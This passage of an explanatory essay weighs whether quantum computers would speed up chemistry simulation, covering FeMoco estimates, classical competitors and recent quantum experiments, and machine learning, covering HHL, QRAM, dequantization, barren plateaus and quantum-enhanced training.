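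e^(−i(A+B)t) ≈ (e^(−iAt/r) e^(−iBt/r))ʳ

Here A and B describe the energy of the field and of the interactions, t is the time in suitable units, and r is the number of steps. The error is at most t²/(2r) times the size of AB − BA, which measures how much the order of the two effects matters. If that size is 2 and t is 1, 100 steps keep the error to at most 0.01, and 200 steps keep it to at most 0.005.

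In a magnet of n atoms where only neighbours interact, the number of gates per step is proportional to n. Electrons are harder to simulate because they repel each other at any distance. For 76 orbitals, the equations contain 76⁴, or about 33 million, combinations of orbitals, many with equal values. The amount of work is large, but it grows as a fixed power of the number of orbitals.

### Reading off an energy

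Many questions in chemistry depend on energies. The speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules must cross, so at room temperature an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted speed about fivefold. Chemists call this level of precision chemical accuracy. The total energy of the 76-orbital model is about −22,140 hartrees (the atomic unit of energy), and 1 kilocalorie per mole is 0.0016 hartrees, so chemical accuracy for this model means an error of about one part in 14 million.

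The standard method of measuring an energy on a quantum computer is phase estimation. It measures how fast a state's amplitude rotates, since that rate is proportional to the energy E. Nobody can observe the rotation of a whole state, so the computer compares a part that has rotated with a part that has not:

1. It applies a Hadamard gate to a control qubit that starts at 0.
2. It simulates the molecule for a time t, but only in the part of the superposition where the control qubit is 1. The amplitude of that part rotates by the angle Et/ħ.
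3. It applies a second Hadamard gate, which makes the two parts interfere. The control qubit now gives 0 with probability cos²(Et/2ħ).

The control qubit always gives 0 if the amplitude has made a whole number of turns, and always gives 1 if it has made an extra half turn. The computer obtains the energy in binary digits by combining runs in which t doubles each time. Halving the permitted error therefore requires a simulation about twice as long.

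*Split-Evolution Quantum Phase Estimation for Particle-Conserving Hamiltonians* (2026) divides the permitted error equally among four sources: the readout, the time steps, the gates and the small terms that the model leaves out.

### Why lowest-energy states are harder

A quantum computer can efficiently simulate how a quantum system changes over time if the system starts in a state that is easy to prepare. No known classical method can do this efficiently for every such system, and there probably isn't one. A quantum computer is itself such a system, so a classical computer that could simulate them all efficiently could also run Shor's algorithm and factor large numbers efficiently.

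Chemists more often want the energy of the ground state, the state with the lowest energy. Phase estimation may give the energy of some other state unless the computer starts close to the ground state. The chance of success equals the square of the overlap between the starting state and the ground state, so an overlap of 0.1 requires about a hundred runs.

In the worst case, even a quantum computer probably cannot find a ground state efficiently. A physicist could represent each region of a map by an atom with three possible states, one per colour, and give neighbouring atoms extra energy whenever their colours match. The lowest energy is then zero exactly when three colours are enough. Every problem in NP can be efficiently converted into a map-colouring problem of this kind, so a machine that always found ground states efficiently could also solve every problem in NP efficiently. Natural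 systems do not always reach their ground states either, and glass, for example, stays disordered for centuries although a crystal would have lower energy.

Real molecules may be easier than the worst case, but Lee, Lee and colleagues argue in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) that this does not guarantee an exponential speed-up. Suppose a molecule consists of 100 nearly independent parts, and a chemist's guess has an overlap of 0.9 with the ground state of each. The overlap for the whole molecule is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so phase estimation would need more than a billion runs. Improving the guess to 0.999 for each part reduces this to one or two runs. But a chemist who can make such a good guess with a classical computer may not need a quantum computer to calculate the energy.

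The computer could instead start with a simpler system in its ground state and change it slowly, as in Kieu's proposal. Lee and colleagues tested this method on a 24-qubit model of a two-iron cluster. The estimated time varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting system, so this method also needs a good guess.

### Estimates for FeMoco

The 76-orbital model describes the iron-molybdenum cofactor, or FeMoco, the part of the enzyme nitrogenase where bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The bacteria do this at ordinary temperatures and pressures, whereas fertiliser factories need several hundred degrees and more than a hundred atmospheres. Chemists still don't fully understand how the enzyme works. FeMoco has been the standard test for quantum algorithms in chemistry since 2017.

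An early estimate, for a smaller model with 54 orbitals, was 111 logical qubits and about 10¹⁵ T gates. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) reports that better algorithms have cut the number of T gates to 340 million, while raising the number of logical qubits to 1,137. If the gates ran one after another at 10 microseconds each, the first program would take about 300 years and the second just under an hour. Much of the saving came from compressing the list of interactions and encoding the energy more directly than with time steps.

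Estimates of the physical hardware needed vary more, because they depend on the type of qubit. *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026) estimates that simulating a large FeMoco model would take 440,000 physical qubits. The table shows two estimates from late 2026, one from *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues) and one from *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues).

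| Estimate | Orbitals | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, trapped ions | 76 | 6.1 million to 15.7 million | 1.4 days |
| Kroell and colleagues, cat qubits | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues, cat qubits | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days |

Koh and colleagues' higher figure includes the extra ions that separate modules need to communicate. Kroell and colleagues work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits. Their low figures assume that flips between 0 and 1 occur only about once in 10¹⁶. If flips occurred once in 10¹¹, the 54-orbital model would need about 12,000 qubits. The times are for a single run of phase estimation, and a poor starting state would require more runs.

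### Classical computers reach FeMoco first

*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) estimated the ground-state energy of the 76-orbital model without a quantum computer. Each metal atom in FeMoco acts like a small magnet that can point up or down. There are 35 relevant patterns of these directions, and tens of thousands of ways to distribute the remaining electrons. Zhai and colleagues realised that most of the difficulty lay in choosing among these candidates, each fairly simple. They started with 78,750 guesses, kept 840, and applied increasingly accurate methods to the most promising.

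They calculated the final energy using two methods with different weaknesses. Coupled cluster theory starts from one arrangement of electrons and adds corrections for moving one, two, three or more electrons at a time. The density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG) stores the state as a chain of small tables and becomes more accurate as the tables grow. Neither calculation was large enough to give the answer directly, so the team extrapolated from both. The results differed by 0.001 hartrees, which is within the 0.0016 hartree threshold for chemical accuracy.

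No theorem guarantees that such extrapolations are right. Zhai and colleagues estimate that a DMRG calculation without extrapolation would take 22.9 hours on the supercomputer Frontier under ideal conditions, compared with 8.6 hours for a quantum computer in a recent estimate. They estimate that the DMRG calculations they actually did would take 46 seconds on Frontier under ideal conditions. That figure understates the work, since the calculations took 2.8 million processor-core hours, which would cost about $114,000 at the cloud price Koh and colleagues use.

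The classical work also produced a much better starting state for phase estimation. Lee and colleagues had found that the best single arrangement in their version of FeMoco made up only about one ten-millionth of the ground state, which implies around ten million runs. Zhai and colleagues allowed spin-up and spin-down electrons to have different orbitals, and found a single arrangement with an overlap of 0.45 with a group of states whose energies are within chemical accuracy of the lowest. That is enough for success within a handful of runs. This supports Lee and colleagues' argument, because the same insight made the quantum calculation practical and the classical one possible.

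Koh and colleagues compared the costs of quantum and classical computing for seven models of molecules. They assumed that an hour on the quantum computer would cost $7,000, the price of exclusive access to a 36-qubit IonQ machine. This assumption favors the quantum computer, since the calculations need millions of qubits. For six of the seven models, the quantum computer would still cost at least five times as much as classical computing. For FeMoco, it would break even at between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how the classical cost is extrapolated.

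A molecule's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. An iron-sulphur cluster with 36 orbitals had a break-even price of about $170, while a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals had one of 11 cents. An AI therefore could not assume that a large molecule needs a quantum computer.

But classical methods can also fail without warning. Koh and colleagues found that published DMRG energies for P450, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs, were too high by up to 0.032 hartrees, or 20 times the threshold for chemical accuracy. The calculations had passed the usual convergence tests but had settled on the wrong state. A quantum computer that started from that state might almost never find the right energy. Two other classical calculations revealed the mistake.

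### How much of chemistry classical methods cover

FeMoco is only one molecule. Lee and colleagues looked for evidence that the computation required by classical methods grows exponentially in typical chemical problems, and found none. For chain-like hydrocarbons with 20 to 120 carbon atoms, the computation required by a coupled cluster method rose almost in proportion to the length of the molecule, while the error per atom stayed about constant. A related method gave similar results for a model magnet with up to 1,000 sites.

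They concluded that exponential speed-ups are probably not generally available for ground-state energies. The group included Preskill and Google's Ryan Babbush, who have no obvious reason to play down quantum computers. They did not rule out exponential speed-ups for particular molecules or smaller speed-ups in general. A polynomial speed-up could still be valuable, because a classical method that runs in polynomial time can be far too slow in practice.

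AI has extended classical methods. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had already measured and doesn't solve the equations of quantum mechanics. Other programs learn to predict the forces between atoms, so they can simulate a molecule's movement without recalculating the behavior of its electrons at every step.

Researchers also train neural networks to represent quantum states. The network takes an arrangement of electrons as input and returns its amplitude, so the computer never has to store the full list of amplitudes. The computer samples arrangements, estimates the energy, and adjusts the network to lower that energy. This works without training data because no state can have an energy below the ground state's. *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025)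 describes QiankunNet, a version built on the same type of network as language models. Based on figures in Koh and colleagues' paper, a FeMoco calculation that combined QiankunNet with a sampling method took 1.75 hours on 1,280 computers.

Density functional theory reduces the computation by replacing the amplitudes with the density of electrons at each point in space. In principle, this density determines the ground-state energy exactly, but nobody knows the exact formula linking the two. Researchers use approximations instead, some of which they now fit with machine learning. For FeMoco, Zhai and colleagues report that the predicted order of the low-energy states depends strongly on the approximation used.

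### Strongly correlated electrons and dynamics

Defenders of quantum simulation answer that these methods are least reliable for molecules and materials whose electrons are strongly correlated, meaning that no single arrangement of the electrons describes them even roughly. Many metal-containing enzymes and some superconductors fall into this group. Spiropulu and Neven argue that this unreliability limits the quality of the data from which classical AI can learn. The argument is reasonable, but its most prominent example, FeMoco, now supports it less strongly.

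The case for simulating dynamics, or how a system changes over time, is stronger because no general classical method exists even in theory. Spiropulu and Neven give the example of a fast helium nucleus slowing down in the hot, dense fuel of a fusion reactor. The fuel reaches conditions like those in Jupiter's core for a billionth of a second or less, so experiments yield little data. A quantum computer could simulate the electrons involved. Lee and colleagues caution that many practical questions about dynamics are easier, because heavy atoms move almost classically, for instance, and contact with the surroundings can destroy the interference that makes a simulation hard.

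### Google's Quantum Echoes

Recent experiments have concentrated on dynamics. In October 2025 Google published Quantum Echoes, an experiment that measured how a small disturbance spreads through 65 qubits on its Willow chip. The chip ran a program, disturbed one qubit, and ran the program backwards. Without the disturbance, the qubits would have returned to their starting state, so any difference from that state shows how far the influence has spread. In the version that is hardest to simulate, the chip runs the program forwards and backwards twice, and different routes through the program interfere. Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years for a measurement that took Willow 2.1 hours, or about 13,000 times as long.

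Each measurement gives an average that another quantum computer can check, unlike the random samples of earlier demonstrations. But the 3.2-year figure is Google's estimate for the classical methods it considered, and a better classical method could reduce it.

Google and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also applied echoes to two molecules with 15 and 28 atoms. The strength of the interaction between two nuclear spins depends on the distance between them. The team measured echoes from the real nuclei, then used Willow to work out which molecular shape would produce them. Both molecules are small enough for classical computers to handle. Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend the method to proteins attached to drugs or cell membranes, for which data are scarce and AlphaFold's predictions are less reliable.

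### The IBM-RIKEN magnet simulation

In July 2026, IBM, the software company Qedma, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the start-up BlueQubit reported a simulation of a magnet under a repeating external drive (Leviatan, Watad and colleagues, 2026, *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation*). Such a magnet usually absorbs energy until its atoms point in random directions. But in small simulations, the magnetisation kept oscillating, with a period about four times that of the drive. The oscillation was weaker in larger magnets, and the team wanted to know whether it would eventually disappear.

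Exact classical simulations of 21, 28 and 35 qubits could not settle this, so the team simulated magnets of 51 and 74 qubits on an IBM chip for up to 30 cycles of the drive. All the qubits started at 0. In each cycle, the chip rotated every qubit and made neighbouring qubits interact, three times.

The chip did not correct errors. Instead, Qedma's software measured the noise, ran many altered versions of the program, and combined the results so that the noise should cancel on average. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the program's length, and the method became impractical after 16 cycles. For later cycles, the team deliberately added noise, measured how the results changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This takes fewer runs but can introduce errors of its own.

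The oscillation weakened only slowly with size. The estimated strength in an infinitely large magnet, based on the small magnets alone, was 0.007, with a 68 per cent range of −0.004 to 0.012, so the true strength could have been zero. Adding the two larger magnets changed the estimate to 0.0096, with a range of 0.008 to 0.011. The conclusion assumes a particular formula for how the strength falls with size, and it applies only to magnets shaped like narrow ladders.

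Classical methods agreed with the chip at first, then became unreliable. One method, which represents the magnet as a network of small tables, was reliable for about 12 cycles when run on an Nvidia H100. RIKEN used another method on 12,888 nodes of its supercomputer Fugaku, tracking about a trillion terms that describe how a measurement depends on the starting state. Two versions of that calculation, which discarded different terms, disagreed after about seven cycles. Leviatan and colleagues estimate that an accurate calculation would need around 10³⁰ terms. According to BlueQubit, RIKEN's work took more than 500,000 processor-core hours.

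The team had no classical results to check the later cycles against, so it repeated some of them on two of Quantinuum's trapped-ion computers. The results agreed within statistical error. IBM (2026) called the work the first quantum advantage with commercially available hardware and software, and the team invited others to reproduce the results on classical computers.

There were good reasons to expect a challenge. In 2023 IBM had simulated a different magnet on 127 qubits, and a classical method soon matched the result. According to the American Physical Society (APS), the physicist Michael Lubasch thought the method suited that particular problem and would not work for every quantum computation. More recently, the company Q-CTRL used an IBM machine to simulate electrons moving along a chain of 60 sites and claimed a 3,000-fold speed-up. *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard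 Quench Dynamics* (2026) reduced this to about 36-fold by using the problem's symmetry and better hardware for the classical calculation. *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (2026) then calculated all 7,260 reported measurements of a 60-site simulation faster than the quantum computer had.

The magnet simulation has held up better so far. In November, *Pauli propagation in adaptive local frames* (Pineda-Jiménez and Collura, 2026) improved the kind of method RIKEN had used, cutting the number of terms by up to a factor of seven in some cases. It did not reproduce the experiment, and a factor of seven is tiny compared with the gap between a trillion terms and 10³⁰. No other group appears to have reproduced the later cycles either. A different kind of classical method might still succeed, as one did for FeMoco.

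### Quantum computers as a source of training data

Even a good quantum computer would be too slow to answer most chemical questions by calculating one energy at a time. How tightly a drug binds to a protein, for example, depends on the many positions that both molecules and the surrounding water can take, each with a different energy. At the 23.6 hours per run that Kroell and colleagues give, one machine would produce at most about 370 FeMoco energies a year. At $7,000 an hour, each energy would cost about $165,000.

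Spiropulu and Neven therefore propose using quantum computers to produce training data for classical AI. The quantum computer would calculate accurate energies for a limited number of molecules. A classical model would learn from them and predict the energies of many others in a fraction of a second. Since a few hundred examples are rarely enough to train a model from scratch, the model could first learn from millions of approximate calculations that take little computing power, then use the accurate ones to correct its errors.

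This arrangement could make a modest number of quantum computers useful to many AI systems without requiring those systems to run on quantum hardware. But the quantum data would have to be better than the best classical data, and Zhai and colleagues also want to train models on their own classical calculations. The plan also assumes that a classical model can learn the pattern from a practical number of examples. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that this may not be true for quantum dynamics.

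Present quantum computers are too noisy to produce such data for difficult molecules, so researchers have tried giving them a smaller part of the calculation. *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026) uses a quantum chip to produce a first list of important electron arrangements, then uses QiankunNet to remove the noise and fill in what is missing. This took 563 hours of H100 time for a two-iron cluster and 7,219 hours for an eight-iron cluster. Koh and colleagues' classical program needed about 544 processor-core hours for a two-iron cluster, and an hour on one core costs far less than an hour on an H100. IBM and RIKEN have also simulated two iron-sulphur molecules using a quantum chip and the whole of the Fugaku supercomputer, in what IBM describes as the largest and most accurate chemistry experiment on a quantum computer.

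### What simulation would not speed up

A better simulation of FeMoco would not by itself produce cheaper fertiliser. Zhai and colleagues call the ground-state energy only a starting point for understanding the enzyme, because the reaction passes through many other states. The 76-orbital model also leaves out most of the surrounding protein. Chemists who understood the reaction would still have to design a catalyst that works outside a cell, make it, check that it lasts, and build factories that use it.

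Medicine has a similar problem on a larger scale. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail, mostly because they cause harm or don't work well enough. A calculation can show that a molecule binds to a protein, but not that blocking the protein will help patients. Simulating a drug's effects throughout the body is unrealistic, because even one human cell contains roughly 10¹⁴ atoms and a quantum computer would need at least one logical qubit for each. Trials also have to run long enough for the disease to progress and for side effects to appear. If modelling took one year of a ten-year project, doing it instantly would save at most that year.

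More accurate predictions could still help researchers rule out poor candidates before testing them. An AI could get some of the same benefit by running more experiments in automated laboratories, measuring molecules directly instead of simulating them. Quantum simulation is most valuable where such experiments are slow, expensive or impossible, as with the fuel in a fusion reactor.

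## Whether quantum computers would improve machine learning on ordinary data

It makes sense to simulate molecules on a quantum computer because they are quantum systems, but most machine learning starts from data already stored as bits, such as text, images and records. A quantum computer could still help if it needed fewer steps or less memory than a classical one, and researchers have claimed exponential savings in both. Most of the claimed speedups have turned out to be smaller when examined. The main claim about memory is newer and is supported by a proof, but it covers only a small part of machine learning.

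### The HHL algorithm

Many learning methods consist mainly of solving linear equations. A program that predicts house prices from floor area, age and other features needs a weight for each feature. The weights that best fit past sales are the solution x of a system Ax = b, where A and b come from the sales data. A classical computer needs at least n steps just to write down n weights.

*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) proposed a method, now called HHL, that prepares a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the weights, without ever writing the weights down. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, enough for a trillion weights.

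A system with two unknowns shows how it works:

0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1

0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0

The matrix A leaves any pair of equal numbers unchanged and halves any pair of opposite numbers, such as 1 and −1. To solve the equations, split b, which is (1, 0), into the equal pair (½, ½) and the opposite pair (½, −½). Then undo what A does to each, keeping the first as it is and doubling the second. The sum is (1.5, −0.5), which is the solution. HHL does the same with amplitudes:

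1. It prepares a qubit with amplitudes 1 and 0, matching b. This state is a superposition of an equal part and an opposite part.
2. It uses phase estimation, the method for finding a molecule's energy, to record the factor for each part (1 or ½) in extra qubits, without measuring them.
3. It rotates one more qubit by an angle that depends on the recorded factor. In the equal part, that qubit ends with amplitude ½ for the outcome 1. In the opposite part, it ends with amplitude 1.
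4. It undoes step 2 and measures the rotated qubit. In 62.5 per cent of runs the outcome is 1, and the first qubit then has amplitudes in the ratio 1.5 to −0.5. In the other runs the computer has to start again.

Measuring the first qubit now gives 0 nine times out of ten. A user who repeats the whole procedure learns that x₁ is about three times as large as x₂ in magnitude, but needs a different measurement to find out that x₂ is negative.

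### Aaronson's four conditions

HHL's running time grows roughly as log(n) × κs/ε. Here s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which A stretches anything, and ε is the permitted error. Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, set out four conditions in 2015 that a problem must meet to keep the exponential speed-up:

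1. **Loading.** The computer must be able to prepare the state for b quickly. If reading b from a list takes n steps, the speed-up is gone before the algorithm starts. It also matters how even the entries are. If b had a single large entry in an unknown place, preparing its state would amount to finding that entry, and the theorem on quantum search rules out doing so exponentially faster.
2. **Sparsity.** Phase estimation needs to apply A as a quantum operation. This is fast if each row has few nonzero entries and the computer can look up where they are. Some other special matrices also work, but a general table of numbers does not.
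3. **Conditioning.** The ratio κ must stay small as the problem grows. In the example it is 2. If some combination of features barely affects the data, κ can be in the millions, and the running time grows with it.
4. **Readout.** The user must want only a summary of x, such as the position of a very large entry or how closely x matches some other list. Learning one particular entry generally takes about n repetitions.

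Some problems meet all four. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum program can be rewritten as a system of equations for HHL, so if Shor's algorithm gives an exponential speed-up, HHL gives one for the equations that encode it. But those equations are very artificial. As of 2015, Aaronson knew of one attempt to work through a practical problem from start to finish, a calculation of how radio waves scatter off smooth objects. A formula describes the shape, so the computer doesn't have to load a long list, and an engineer wants only a few numbers at the end. But the researchers could not rule out an equally fast classical method for a problem with so many restrictions.

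Machine learning meets the conditions less well than radio engineering does. Its data usually come from the world rather than from a formula, and users normally want the model itself.

### Quantum random access memory

Most proposals deal with the first condition by assuming QRAM, a device that lets a quantum computer look up many stored items in superposition. Dervovic, Herbster and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum linear systems algorithms*, discuss it as part of HHL. In the best-known design, the stored items sit at the ends of a branching tree of switches. The qubits that hold the address set the switches, and an address in superposition opens many paths at once. A lookup among n items is fast because it passes through only log n levels, but the tree needs about n switches. For a trillion items it would need about a trillion switches, all working without disturbing the superposition, while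 the Helios quantum computer has 98 qubits.

Aaronson adds that the switches must be passive, because if every stored number needed its own active processor, those processors could together solve the equations in about (log n)² steps without a quantum computer. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that error correction raises a similar problem, because keeping a QRAM running takes so much classical control hardware that the hardware could often do the job directly. Spiropulu and Neven are much more hopeful about QRAM, but they also say that nobody yet knows how to make one that is both fast and protected from errors at a reasonable cost.

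### Dequantization

Even a perfect QRAM would not guarantee a speed-up, because a fair comparison would give the classical computer an equally convenient memory. In 2013, Seth Lloyd and two colleagues proposed a quantum method for deciding which of two clusters a new item belongs to. The method compares two lists of n numbers by estimating their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. This takes about log(n)/ε steps, where ε is the allowed error, and they described it as an exponential speed-up.

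Aaronson pointed out that random sampling does nearly as well. For two lists u and v, each with squared entries that add up to 1, a program picks a position i at random, with probability uᵢ², and calculates vᵢ/uᵢ. The average result is exactly the inner product. For u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the program gets 1.33 with probability 0.36 and 0.75 with probability 0.64, which averages to the inner product, 0.96. About 1/ε² samples are enough for an error of ε, however long the lists are. For an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 samples, against about 100 steps of the quantum method, so the quantum advantage is quadratic rather than exponential.

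In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, turned this idea into a much more general technique. She had set out to prove that no classical algorithm could match a well-known quantum method for recommending products, but instead found one that does. The quantum method assumed that customers' preferences depend on a few underlying tastes, and that the data are stored in a structure from which a QRAM can prepare quantum states. Tang showed that the same structure lets a classical program sample entries with probability proportional to their squares, and that a modest number of samples is enough to capture the underlying tastes. Matching a supposed quantum speed-up with a classical algorithm in this way is called dequantization. She and others soon dequantized several more quantum learning methods.

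The classical versions are slower by a polynomial factor, which can be large, and they need data with few underlying patterns. Researchers have not yet found a comparable classical version of HHL for sparse equations without that property, or of quantum algorithms for tasks in which classical sampling misses the relevant structure. Aaronson gives the example of comparing one list with the Fourier transform of another. For lists of n entries, a quantum computer needs about log n steps, while he and Ambainis proved that a classical one needs at least about √n/log n. Random samples of the second list reveal very little about its Fourier transform, since every entry of the transform depends on the whole list.

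### Trainable quantum circuits

Another approach is to copy what worked for neural networks, without seeking proofs. The programmer builds a quantum circuit with adjustable rotation angles, feeds in an example by setting some of the angles, and measures the output. A classical computer then changes the remaining angles to improve the result. The thesis *When Quantum Meets AI* (Hur, 2026) treats such circuits as one of the two main approaches to near-term quantum machine learning. In the other, a fixed circuit measures how similar two examples are, and a classical program does the learning.

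Training a quantum circuit runs into a problem called the barren plateau. A classical network learns by calculating how its error would change if each weight changed slightly. A quantum circuit has adjustable angles instead of weights, and Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed in 2018 that in large circuits with random starting angles, the resulting changes in error are almost always exponentially small. With 50 qubits, a typical change is around 2⁻²⁵, or 3 parts in 100 million. The average of R measurements is off by about 1/√R, so detecting such a change takes about 10¹⁵ runs. At a microsecond per run, that is more than 30 years for one angle. In the lecture notes *Quantum machine learning*, Grigoryan (2026) teaches students to check when this problem makes gradient descent useless.

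Researchers can avoid the plateau by restricting the circuit. Hur uses a classical neural network to choose the angles that represent each image. In his tests, these circuits could express fewer functions than the standard ones but were easier to train. However, Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that the restrictions that provably avoid barren plateaus generally confine the circuit to a small part of its space of states. They argued that a classical computer can then usually simulate the circuit, sometimes after a first round of quantum measurements. They did not prove this for every circuit, and a good choice of starting angles might still lead to a circuit that is both trainable and hard to simulate.

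In the most careful comparison of quantum and classical models, standard classical models did better overall, without special adjustment. Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu ran the comparison in 2024, testing 12 popular quantum models in simulation on 160 datasets drawn from six kinds of yes-or-no classification task. Removing the entanglement from a quantum model often left it just as good or improved it, which suggests that what these models learned did not depend on quantum effects.

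The datasets had to be small enough to simulate, so the result may not hold for large quantum computers. Spiropulu and Neven make this point about the whole field. Neural networks became useful through trial and error, long before anyone could explain why they work, and quantum versions can't be tested fairly until the machines are bigger. That is a reason to keep testing, but neural networks had early successes on real tasks to justify the effort. The task in Hur's hardware experiments was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, which a simple classical program does almost perfectly.

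### Training neural networks exponentially faster

The most ambitious claim about speed is that a quantum computer could train ordinary neural networks. In a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a scheme whose running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) explain the scheme and calculate how long it would take to run in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*.

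HHL solves linear equations, but training a neural network is not linear. The scheme handles this with Carleman linearisation, a technique from 1932. Suppose a network had one parameter u, and each training step changed it to 0.9u + 0.05u². The technique treats u² as a second unknown, w, so the rule for u becomes 0.9u + 0.05w, which is linear. Squaring the original rule for u gives the rule for w, which is 0.81w plus terms in u³ and u⁴, and the scheme drops those terms. Starting from u = 0.5, two exact steps give 0.42695 and two linear steps give 0.42638.

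The scheme assigns a new unknown to every product of two or three of a network's d parameters, which makes about d³ unknowns. It then writes the equations for all the training steps as one linear system. For a million parameters and 100 steps, the system has about 10²⁰ unknowns. A classical computer could not store them, but 67 qubits have enough amplitudes to represent them.

Aaronson's conditions apply to this system. The scheme keeps the system sparse by assuming that each parameter's update depends on only a few other parameters, which requires first removing most of the network's connections. It keeps κ small by assuming that errors shrink from one step to the next. Wolf and colleagues note that this second assumption rules out any direction in which the error surface is flat or curves downwards, and ordinary neural networks have many such directions. Reading out the result is practical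 only if nearly all the trained weights are zero.

Wolf and colleagues estimated the crossover point at three levels, each counting more of the work than the last. The table gives their results for a network with 100 nonzero weights.

| Level | Quantum side | Classical side | Parameters at crossover | Time at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One run of the equation solver | A classical solver for the same equations | 10³ | 10⁹ seconds |
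| II | The solver with loading and readout | The same classical solver | 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ seconds |
| III | Level II plus one gradient calculation | Ordinary training for 100 steps | 10²¹ | Over 10²⁰ seconds |

At Level I, the quantum computer overtakes the conventional one at a modest problem size, but the run takes about 30 years. The jump to Level II comes from readout. Each measurement destroys the state, so the solver must run again for the next one. Recovering r weights with an error of ε takes about r³/ε² runs, or ten billion for 100 weights and an error of 0.01.

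Level III compares the quantum method with ordinary gradient descent, because nobody trains a network by solving for d³ unknowns. The running time of gradient descent grows only in proportion to d. By Wolf and colleagues' formulas, ordinary training takes about 0.18 seconds per parameter on their assumed classical machine. A single quantum run takes nearly 600 years at this size, and ten billion of them take about 2 × 10²⁰ seconds. The network therefore needs about 10²¹ parameters before ordinary training takes as long. Wolf and colleagues put the crossover for the full pipeline above 10²⁰ parameters and 10¹⁹ seconds, which is more than 20 times the age of the universe.

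The gradient calculation also removes the exponential speed-up. Setting up the quantum computer's equations requires the gradient, which describes how the network's error depends on each parameter, and computing it takes a classical calculation whose length is proportional to d. The quantum method needs this calculation once, while ordinary training needs it at each of the 100 steps. So however large the network is, the quantum method could be at most about 100 times faster.

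Several of the assumptions favour the quantum computer. The classical machine performs only 10⁹ operations per second, about a millionth of the speed of one H100 chip. A quantum T gate takes 10 nanoseconds, whereas Babbush and colleagues estimated 170 microseconds for the comparable Toffoli gate. The estimate leaves out the resources needed to prepare magic states and those used by runs that fail. It also assumes the quantum computer returns only 100 weights, while ordinary training returns all of them.

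Other assumptions favour classical computers. Wolf and colleagues based their estimate on an older equation solver, because nobody has published a full hardware estimate for the faster one in Liu's scheme. If the faster solver's hidden constants were similar, it would cut the work by a factor of about 400,000 and, with every other assumption unchanged, bring the time at crossover down to about 13 million years. The estimate also assumes that the quantum runs happen one after another, although separate machines could share them. Better readout methods may also exist.

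No plausible correction would make the scheme useful for networks like today's. Wolf and colleagues find no crossover at Level II or III if a tenth of the weights are nonzero. Increasing a network's size favours the quantum computer only if the number of nonzero weights grows more slowly than the fifth root of the total number of weights. The fifth root of a trillion is about 250. The scheme might still suit systems whose equations follow a compact rule, because the computer can generate those equations without first calculating a gradient.

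Spiropulu and Neven rely on a different algorithm, for certain wide and deep networks. With n training examples and a similar number of weights, they say, t passes through the data take about t·n² steps on a classical computer but only n + t·log n on a quantum computer, where the n steps are for loading the data into a QRAM once. For a trillion examples and ten passes, that is 10²⁵ steps classically and about 10¹² on a quantum computer. With a gap that large, the quantum computer could be faster even if its gates were very slow, so the claim depends almost entirely on whether anyone can build a QRAM for a trillion items.

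### A language model with a quantum part

In May 2026, researchers used a quantum chip to help run a language model that people actually use. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they added a small component to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and ran that component on a 156-qubit IBM machine. Most of the team work for Multiverse Computing, which sells quantum-inspired software for compressing AI models.

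The component, in one of the model's 32 layers, divides the 4,096 numbers that pass through it into 1,024 groups of four and applies a small rotation to each group. Four numbers fit into the amplitudes of two qubits, so a chip can perform each rotation as a two-qubit program. Measuring the qubits 8,192 times gives the sizes of the four new numbers but not their signs, so the program reuses the signs of the old ones.

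The component has 6,144 adjustable parameters, which a classical computer trained. It lowered the model's perplexity from 8.877 to 8.752, a drop of 1.4 per cent. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

Aizpurua and colleagues say that the hardware run shows the method is feasible but shows no computational advantage. A classical computer can carry out this kind of two-qubit rotation with 16 multiplications. The 1.4 per cent figure also came from a classical computer, because measuring perplexity on the chip would have taken too long. The chip processed complete prompts, including two test questions that the modified model answers correctly and the original gets wrong. On a large general-knowledge test, the two versions' scores differed by 0.2 percentage points.

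The chip took three minutes to process the first token and almost four and a half hours to process a full sequence. It replaced about 16,000 classical multiplications per token. An ordinary, unrestricted matrix in the same place lowered perplexity by 3.3 per cent, although it used about 2,700 times as many parameters.

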